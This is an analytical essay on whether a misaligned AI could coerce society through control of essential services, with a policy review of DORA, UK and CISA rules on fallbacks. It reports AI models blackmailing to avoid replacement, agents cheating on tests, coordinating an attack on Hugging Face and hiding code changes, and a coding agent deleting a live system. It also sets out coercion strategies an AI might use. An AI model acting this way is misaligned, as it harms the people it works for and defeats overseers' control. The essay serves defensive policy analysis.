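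Installing a new model in Maven was quicker than adapting the system to it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Maven used prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Staff had to reconfigure the data going into the models, check that the replacements worked as expected and get security approval for them. Analysts also had to learn what mistakes the new models tended to make. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's instead.

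Other customers switched much faster. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the first week. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models for any part of its work. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had pulled back from using Claude for defence and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These statements need some caution, since Lockheed had an interest in reassuring its customers, and trade associations told the court that the ban had thrown contractors' workflows into disarray. (They were supporting Anthropic's case, so they had an interest too.)

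If Lockheed's statement is accurate, the broad-control claim holds for Lockheed, because a threat to withhold Claude would have given Anthropic little power over a company that already used other models. The Pentagon was much more vulnerable to losing Claude because it had not set up an alternative in advance.

We can't be sure that Claude was a chokepoint even for the Pentagon, because nobody tested how long the military could do without it. Trump wrote that "we don't need it", and American forces had managed without language models until 2024. But his government kept using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a security risk. That suggests officials thought an immediate stop during the war with Iran would be harmful, though not necessarily unacceptable.

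Competition also helps a customer only if rivals offer better terms. OpenAI said it had sought protections like Anthropic's, and after public criticism it amended its agreement to strengthen them. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, changing supplier would not have freed the Pentagon from the restriction it objected to.

Michael now says relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and he wants several on the same terms. He says Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find xAI's Grok faster. Having several contracts won't protect the Pentagon much, though, unless it also keeps a second model approved, connected to Maven and familiar to the analysts. The Pentagon got its first replacement contract within hours but spent most of the next seven months on those other steps.

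## How a misaligned AI differs from a striker, a supplier or a criminal

The strikers, suppliers and criminals who stopped essential services wanted familiar things such as higher pay, political change or a ransom, and they risked losing wages, customers or their liberty. A misaligned AI could want something different and would lose no wages. Many copies of it can also run at once, and its developer can delete it. Some of these differences would let it coerce people with less control than a union needs, while others would make it need more.

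### Would an AI make threats at all?

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment published by Anthropic in 2025 that tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model received information that someone was about to take it offline and replace it, and that this person was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless the person kept it running.

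Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, a model could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. According to Anthropic, the models acknowledged the ethical problem and went ahead anyway.

The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic itself called the emergency-alert one "extremely contrived". The blackmail scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and little else to work with, so the 96% rate applies to that scenario and not to models in real use. A model might also have treated the scenario as a test or a story. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage from *Agentic Misalignment* saying that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

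The main follow-ups also come from Anthropic, so they are less independent than one would like. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. But good results in the tests may not extend to other situations. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on similar artificial dilemmas, yet the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Training on examples in which the model gave difficult advice about a dilemma it did not face itself achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and seemed more likely to carry over to new situations. Later in 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described four more kinds of failure in simulated deployments, with examples such as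 altering records and hiding a code change.

A perfect score on the blackmail test is only mildly reassuring, because blackmailing one person at work is very different from withholding electricity from a country. The original high blackmail rates show that some 2025 models would threaten a person when a threat served their goal. But nobody measured whether a real person would have given in, and a secret about one employee gives no leverage over a society, so the experiment has almost no bearing on how much control an AI would need for its threats to work.

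### Copies that act together

A union has to persuade thousands of people to stop work on the same day. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI organised a cyberattack, which took comparable coordination, in about three days.

OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

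Two of the findings bear on coercion. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". That would be a high turnout for a strike. Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest.

Copies of a model may not always act together. These agents had a common problem because many faced tasks that they could not solve honestly. A model that clears payments and a copy that balances a grid would need some other shared aim. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain much of their behaviour. Their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflicts, and activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators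 that Wijk and colleagues had identified.

If copies do act together, an AI needs less control for two reasons. First, the copies' shares of a function add up. Three payment firms with 15% of the market each amount to one provider with 45% if they all run on the same model lineage. Second, copies can stop several functions at once, and each stoppage then makes the others harder to repair. Spain's power stations would have been much harder to restart if the people restarting them had been unable to telephone one another.

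Copies that act together risk leaving evidence, as the agents at OpenAI did in tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Copies that reason alike might coordinate without messages, but we can't learn from the incident whether they would, because these agents wrote to one another constantly.

### Repairs that need an AI

Wijk and colleagues also had trouble finding out what had happened. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read these by hand in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had made up about 5% of the agents involved. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they did not catch for some time.

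The three investigators never noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage on this occasion but expects that to change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

People can often restore a minimum service without understanding why the old one stopped, which limits the coercive power an AI gains from being needed to diagnose the fault. A grid operator, for example, can return to manual control and investigate later. But an operator who plans to switch to a backup system has to know whether the backup has the same flaw or the same aims. If only a model from the suspect lineage can check that quickly, the substitution time includes the time needed to find someone else to do it.

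Lost skill is probably the bigger problem. Suppose an AI does all of a job that a city depends on. The city can manage with half the normal service, and the staff it has kept could restore 60% by hand within a day. If the city can wait a day, the AI has no chokepoint. Ten years later, half the staff have retired without being replaced, and the rest could restore only 30%. The AI now has a chokepoint, even though it did all of the work from the start. In 1974 the Army estimated that training soldiers to run Northern Ireland's electricity system would take at least two years, which gives some idea of how long it could take to rebuild lost skill.

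### Other AIs as substitutes or allies

A replacement AI could take over the work much faster than a newly trained engineer could. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control, mentions in passing in its essay *Takeover Not Required* that AI makes it easier to switch software. Switching used to mean laboriously rebuilding the system and converting old data, which AI can increasingly do in the background. Because substitution is faster, a coercer needs to control a larger share of a function. This would have helped the Pentagon less than one might hope, since people would be reluctant to leave testing and security approval to the new model.

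The new model could also join the coercer. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too. Both models came from the same company, so this is weak evidence about what a rival developer's model would do. If two lineages did cooperate, a function that used one as the backup for the other would have no backup, as in the illustration where two lineages together could very probably stop something.

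A second AI may have reasons not to join the first in withholding its services. If it is misaligned, it may not share the first one's aims and might gain more by taking over its work, as strikebreakers do, and if it isn't misaligned, it should do the job. An operator can't easily tell in advance whether the second AI is misaligned, and a backup that joins the coercer is worse than no backup, because the operator will have let its human staff go in reliance on it.

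People could also intervene by cutting off the AI's access to cloud computing. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that the reasoning of the most capable agents runs through a few cloud companies, which they value mainly as a place to detect an AI that has escaped control. However, the substitute for the AI's services may be running in the same data centre, which would complicate cutting off the AI.

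### Would the first threat be the last?

One argument for the broad-control claim starts from the AI's need to show that it is behind a stoppage:

1. Showing this tells its operator and its developer which system to remove, as it would after a deliberate blackout.
2. If it controls only one function, they will remove it as soon as they have a substitute.
3. So control of one function gives it only a brief advantage, and an AI that wants anything lasting needs broad control before it makes its first threat.

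A criminal can avoid the first step by staying anonymous. An AI could pretend to be a criminal gang and might get money that way, but a gang has no obvious reason to demand that a developer cancel a model's replacement.

Removing an AI is also easier to order than the 1981 dismissals of striking US air traffic controllers, since nobody has to prosecute a model or give it a legal hearing. But how quickly it can be removed depends on how soon a substitute is ready, because deleting an AI that balances the grid stops the balancing.

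The main reply to this argument is that the AI may be able to use a brief advantage to gain a lasting one. Suppose the AI controls payments clearing and demands control of the telephone network. If it gets the network before anyone can replace it at the clearing house, it can next threaten to withhold both services. Each concession would then make the next demand harder for the government to refuse.

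I doubt that this would work if the AI openly asked for a second essential service, because a frightened government would be very unlikely to give one to a system that is already abusing the first. Connecting the model to an unfamiliar network, testing it and giving it permission to act could also easily take longer than finding a substitute for it at the clearing house. A copy of the AI's weights, which is what the strikers in Clymer and colleagues' scenario want, would be quicker to hand over and harder to take back, but somebody would also have to supply a data centre to run them.

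Small demands seem more dangerous. An AI could ask the clearing house to postpone a contract with a rival developer, or to cancel next month's practice at clearing payments by hand. Both look like minor concessions, and a manager short of money might have cancelled the practice anyway. Yet either would lengthen the time needed to replace the AI, or at least keep it from getting shorter, so the AI could ask for more the following year.

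Those who think coercion needs broad control can also argue that a patient AI wouldn't risk making a threat while it had only one function. Suppose that such a threat has a 20% chance of succeeding and gaining the AI a second function, and that a threat made with two functions has a 50% chance of succeeding. If any failure leads to the AI's removal, the chance that both threats succeed is 10%. An AI that made no threats and did good work might be given both functions anyway.

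A model that its developer plans to replace next month gains nothing by waiting, though. Even a 20% chance of success would be better than none. The models in the blackmail experiment were in roughly this position. Early threats are therefore most likely to come from systems facing replacement, and a system that threatens early will tend to have less control than one that waits, so people have a good chance of surviving the threat and learning from it. An AI that expects to stay in service for years has less reason to threaten anyone until it controls a great deal.

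### Promises on both sides

Complying with a demand makes sense only if it ends the harm. Strikers want their jobs back and a supplier wants next month's revenue, so both have a reason to resume work. A ransomware gang has little reason to keep its word beyond its reputation with future victims, which is not always enough. Change Healthcare paid BlackCat a ransom in 2024 and then faced a second demand over the same stolen data.

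An AI's best reason to restore a service is that it still needs people, who build its chips and maintain the power stations that supply it. Ruining them would be self-defeating for as long as that lasts. But the same reasoning would allow it to restore the service and make another demand in the spring. Nobody could sue it for breaking its word. Its developer might retrain it into a model that behaves differently, and a promise from one copy might not bind the rest. (The agents at OpenAI did develop rules for sharing equipment, with signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO", but they didn't always follow them.)

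Exchanging a little at a time can help when neither side trusts the other. If the demand is for money, a city could pay a tenth of it for each tenth of the electricity that comes back. This doesn't work for a model's weights, because half of them are useless without the other half, so the outcome depends on who hands over the last piece.

The AI has to trust the government too, and this may be the harder part. Once the government has its grid back, it has every reason to remove the AI immediately, and few people would blame it for breaking a promise made under threat. The Ulster strikers did not have this worry, because London couldn't easily restore the Executive once it had fallen. An AI would therefore want an irreversible concession in advance, or would restore the electricity while keeping the ability to cut it off again. Either way, conceding would only suspend the threat, which makes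 it less attractive to the government.

Because neither side trusts the other, an AI needs more control, at least for large demands. It has one advantage over strikers in that it loses no wages, and it could hold out for months if its own computers keep working. Keeping them working is easier for an AI that withholds payment clearing than for one that withholds electricity.

### Dependence without a threat

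An AI may not need to threaten anyone to stay in use. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after declaring Anthropic a security risk, though Claude had not demanded it. People leave a system on when switching it off would be too disruptive, which we can call passive dependence.

Passive dependence on an AI resembles what Schelling called deterrence more than compellence, because it discourages people from removing the AI but doesn't make them do anything new. It requires no demand, deadline or promise, so an AI with a single function and no good substitute can benefit from it. Whether the AI gains more than this depends on whether people keep handing more over to it.

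*Takeover Not Required* argues that they will, and that an AI will therefore have no need to seize anything. The argument has four steps:

1. People give AI control of important systems because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. The most capable system gets the most work, so any system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be running much of the economy already.
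2. Caution loses money. Suppose that two investment firms have equally good AIs and both AIs trade better than people do. The firm that checks every recommendation makes far fewer trades than the firm that checks none, and falls behind.
3. Nobody has the authority to switch everything off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. After an outcry over the cost and the danger, President Hoover settled for a minute in which people could dim their lights if they wished.
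4. Going back gets harder with each new system. If an AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves from 100 a week to 200, removing it means losing 100 patients a week, even though 100 saved was normal not long before.

*Superintelligence Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion with more emphasis on speed and skill. Once business runs at the speed of AI, firms need more AI to keep up, and they put it in charge of whole departments and supply chains that no person could manage. People lose the skills they would need to take back control. Armies can't give up AI either, because an army without it would lose to one that has it. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible at the time.

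Some evidence supports the early steps. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts on AI and security, report that operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful and gradually give it authority they never meant to give. They also describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. This leads to what Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call a "state of vulnerability", in which a society's AI systems have, or could get, enough access and permissions to escape control as soon as something goes wrong. Passive dependence can therefore give an AI a chokepoint years before it has any goal of using it.

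The third and fourth steps of the MIRI argument are weaker. Edison's tribute offered nothing in return for the danger, so the objections to it are unsurprising. The FAA needed no national consensus for its ground stop in November 2026. That stop lasted only four hours, and three days without the internet would surely be a different matter, as MIRI's essay says. But a government facing one misbehaving system wouldn't have to switch off the internet.

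The hospital example compares the AI with no AI. A hospital that distrusted its system would look for another, and according to the essay, AI is making it easier to switch. If the next-best system saves 180 patients a week, switching would lose 20 lives a week rather than 100. That loss is still terrible, but a hospital might accept it for a month rather than leave patients to a system it had reason to fear. The loss would be the full 100 only if every available AI were under suspicion or all of them belonged to one lineage.

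How much less disruptive an interruption becomes depends on preparation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to the switch, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper says this is not inevitable, because independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work and tested changeover procedures all reduce the disruption. A fallback also has to be unaffected by the failure it is meant to cover, and extra copies of the dangerous system may only make it harder to stop. The paper's analysis is conceptual and includes no data, but it is consistent with the contrast between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin when each had to give up Claude.

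Testing a fallback also does harm, and passive dependence increases that harm. In the essay's hospital, one full day of practice without any AI would cause about 14 deaths, so the managers would have good reason never to hold one. They could practise on one ward at a time, in simulation, or with the AI still running and ready to take over. Each of these is safer than a full day without the AI, but shows less reliably how the staff would manage if it stopped.

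## Rules that protect critical services from a single supplier

Hospital managers may never practise working without AI if the timing is left to them, but a regulator can require it. In the EU, most financial firms already have to practise switching to their backup systems at least once a year. Lawmakers wrote such rules with crashes and cyberattacks in mind, so the rules protect people less well when a supplier deliberately withholds a service than when it is unable to provide one.

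### Banks and their suppliers in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), binds most of the EU's roughly 22,000 banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms. Several of its requirements shorten substitution time. All but the smallest firms must keep enough spare computing capacity for their own business and test switching to it every year. A firm also needs a tested exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify an alternative, either another supplier or the firm's own staff and systems. The contract must require the old supplier to keep providing its service during the move.

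DORA also lets three EU supervisory authorities designate the suppliers that the financial sector depends on most. Their criteria include market share, how hard it would be to move data and work to another supplier, and whether firms rely on the supplier indirectly through subcontractors. These criteria fit the definition of a chokepoint much better than a count of customers would.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025. The 19 listed companies provide cloud computing, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These categories do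 not include developing AI models, although Google and Microsoft also do that.

The authorities can inspect these suppliers, demand documents and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is less than two days' turnover, or about 0.5% of annual turnover. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face this fine, but it must explain why within 60 days, and the authorities can publicise a poor explanation.

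Under DORA, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a supplier. But a bank that depends on its cloud supplier can't obey such an order quickly, and DORA requires regulators to consider the disruption and give firms time to adjust. The longer a bank needs to replace its supplier, the less leverage both the bank and the regulator have, because a supplier that would take a year to replace knows that regulators will be reluctant to order the change.

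Little had emerged by late 2026 about what the authorities had found at the 19 companies.

### The UK's first four critical third parties

The UK has a separate regime for the suppliers themselves, which it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set and enforce the rules. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that the rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it. The rules therefore applied to no company for the first eighteen months.

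UK financial regulators began overseeing critical third parties on 13 July 2026, starting with companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators want each company to have robust arrangements for identifying, managing and recovering from disruption. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) adds that the oversight covers only the companies' systemic services to finance, and that banks are still responsible for the risks their suppliers pose.

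Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). None of the first four providers designated mainly develops AI models. The Treasury could add one that does, since the law doesn't limit the number of designations, but HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation to take about six months after the regulators recommend it.

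### Two hours to recover

Under international principles, payment systems should recover within two hours. EU law makes the same limit binding on central counterparties and central securities depositories, which work alongside payment systems. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade, so neither loses out if the other goes bust. A central securities depository keeps the record of who owns shares and bonds and updates it when a trade settles.

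The European Union's technical standards under DORA require both to be able to restore their critical functions within two hours. Stock exchanges and other trading venues must resume "within or close to 2 hours". A central counterparty must also complete the day's payments on time in all circumstances, keep a second processing site in a location with different geographical risks, and include its members and outside suppliers in its tests.

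National regulators enforce these limits with orders and penalties, but not yet on the operators of payment systems, which DORA leaves out. According to its preamble, the European Commission should consider adding them, and member states could borrow from DORA in the meantime. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the limits work, because firms report the weaknesses found in their tests to their own management, though depositories must send the results to regulators too.

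A two-hour limit caps the time substitution can take, as a defence against coercion must. But the substitute is usually the operator's own second site, which helps after a flood or a fire. It helps much less if both sites run the same faulty software, as Microsoft's email servers did in November 2026, and not at all if whoever controls both sites refuses to work.

### AI in power stations and waterworks

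*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers AI in the computers that control physical machinery. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries, published it on 3 December 2025 for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

Unlike the financial rules, the guidance deals directly with what happens when an AI stops working. It advises operators to:

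- build in failsafes that return the process to traditional automation or manual operation;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI in an emergency;
- limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved;
- keep the power to switch AI features off;
- ask whether a product can run on their own premises, without a constant connection to the vendor.

The last of these can deprive a vendor of an off switch, which Anthropic also lacked for the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

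CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a machine's vibration, and advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. An AI would have little leverage from threatening to withhold its services from a plant that followed all of this advice.

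The document is voluntary by its own terms, though, and it doesn't require operators to report whether they have adopted it, so we can't easily tell how many had done so a year later.

### What each kind of rule can fix

Society has a weakest-link defence across its essential functions, so it makes sense to set a minimum standard for every one of them. DORA does this within most of finance. Outside finance, the advice on AI is voluntary. That seems the wrong way round, because Irish shoppers managed without their banks for six months in 1970, while a patient on a home ventilator may have only a few hours of battery. (The contrast is less stark than it sounds. Grid operators have other obligations, such as holding reserves, and large payments between banks can't wait six months either.)

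A fallback within one function is closer to a best-shot good, so each bank would rather let the others provide it, as Varian's model predicts. DORA partly avoids this problem by making each firm keep enough spare capacity for itself, but its rules on spare capacity don't require a bank to keep room for a rival's customers.

Exit plans have the same weakness. Suppose a hundred banks use one cloud company and all their exit plans name the same alternative. Each bank could test its plan alone and pass, but these separate tests would not show how far the alternative could expand to serve all of them. If the cloud company stopped serving everyone, the banks would all turn to the alternative at once and have to queue, much as hospitals did when Change Healthcare went down. DORA allows the EU authorities to organise joint exercises that would expose the problem, but does not require them to.

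DORA also requires each firm to weigh the costs and benefits of using several suppliers. This is sensible for the firm, but the firm's calculation will leave out most of the harm that its failure would do to other people.

### A second lineage, or people who can do the work

None of these rules requires a backup from a different model lineage. This is true of DORA's provisions on backups, testing and suppliers, its technical standards on continuity, and the CISA guidance. The UK regime binds designated suppliers rather than their customers, so it doesn't require a bank to keep a second model ready.

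None of these rules requires an organisation to keep staff who can run the function without AI, either. The CISA guidance comes closest, but it is voluntary, and its failsafe can be older automation instead of people. The EU's technical standards require firms to plan for the absence of key staff, but not for the absence of an AI model that has taken over the staff's work.

A bank could therefore comply with DORA by replacing one AI supplier with another whose product runs on the same underlying model. If the model were the problem, following the exit plan would not solve it.

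### Paying for capacity that sits idle

One objection to requiring better fallbacks is that idle capacity is expensive. The European Union gave weight to similar burdens on firms when it decided against strict limits on how much they may depend on one supplier. DORA's preamble argues that such limits might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts.

That is a decent argument against caps, but a fallback requirement would still let a bank give all its work to one supplier, provided it could move the essential part elsewhere in time.

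The cost also depends on how many providers share the function. Suppose that society needs 85% of normal service and that all providers are the same size. The share formula then gives the spare capacity that each must hold so that the others can cover for any one that stops. (The numbers are invented, as before.)

| Number of independent providers | Spare capacity each needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
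| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 7 | None |

The objection is strong with two providers, since few businesses could afford to keep 70% extra capacity for an emergency that may never come, but it is much weaker with five. However, five small providers may each be less efficient than two large ones, and every customer has to arrange in advance to use more than one.

Lowering the minimum service reduces the need for spare capacity even further. If people can manage with half of normal service, two equal providers need no spare capacity. A bank might lower its minimum by deciding beforehand to process wages and payments to food suppliers first and let share trading wait. DORA already partly takes this approach by requiring firms to identify their critical functions and concentrating its strictest rules on them.

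Someone still has to pay for any spare capacity that remains. DORA charges designated suppliers for the cost of overseeing them, in proportion to their turnover, but these fees don't currently fund backups. A government could fund a shared fallback with a similar levy, so that no firm could leave the others to pay for it.

### Backups that share a hidden supplier

Those figures assume that the providers are independent. If two of the five belong to one lineage, they stop together, and the other three have to expand by 42% instead of 6%. A country could therefore pay for spare capacity that looks ample and still fall well short.

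Regulators can find some of these connections. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and the EU authorities used those registers to draw up their list of 19. DORA also requires firms to consider whether their suppliers are closely connected to one another. CISA suggests that operators ask vendors which software components their products contain and where the AI models run. These measures should often reveal when two AI vendors rent computers from the same cloud company.

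A register of contracts could miss a shared base model. Two vendors can each download the same free model, adapt it and sell the result under different names, without a contract with each other or with the original developer. Regulators could easily fix much of this by asking every vendor which base model it uses. It would be harder to find out whether two models with different bases had picked up the same flaw from similar training.

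### Fallbacks that nobody has tried

A planned backup can also fail to work in practice, as part of Spain's restart plan did in April 2025. DORA's yearly tests address this problem well for a firm's own backup systems. Its rule on exit plans is looser, since firms only have to test them "sufficiently" and review them periodically.

The EU's technical standards require firms to plan for scenarios including a supplier's failure or insolvency, insider attacks and widespread power cuts. The list doesn't include a supplier that could provide the service but refuses. This gap may matter less than it appears to, because technicians switch to a backup in much the same way whatever the reason for losing the service.

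DORA requires contracts to promise assistance during incidents, the return of data and a transition period, but a supplier that wanted to coerce its customers would break all these promises. If the AI misbehaved but its developer was honest, the developer could still return the data and perhaps supply an older model. A realistic test would therefore assume no help from the AI, and at least sometimes none from its developer.

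Tests are also short. DORA's technical standards call for tests of whether critical functions can run on the backup "for a sufficient period of time", without fixing a number of days. Against a coercer, the fallback has to last until a permanent replacement is ready, which took the Pentagon several months. No bank will run on its emergency system for that long as an exercise. A one-day test can show that the fallback starts and that the staff know what to do, but it would not have shown the FAA in 1981 how its supervisors would cope after two months of 60-hour weeks.
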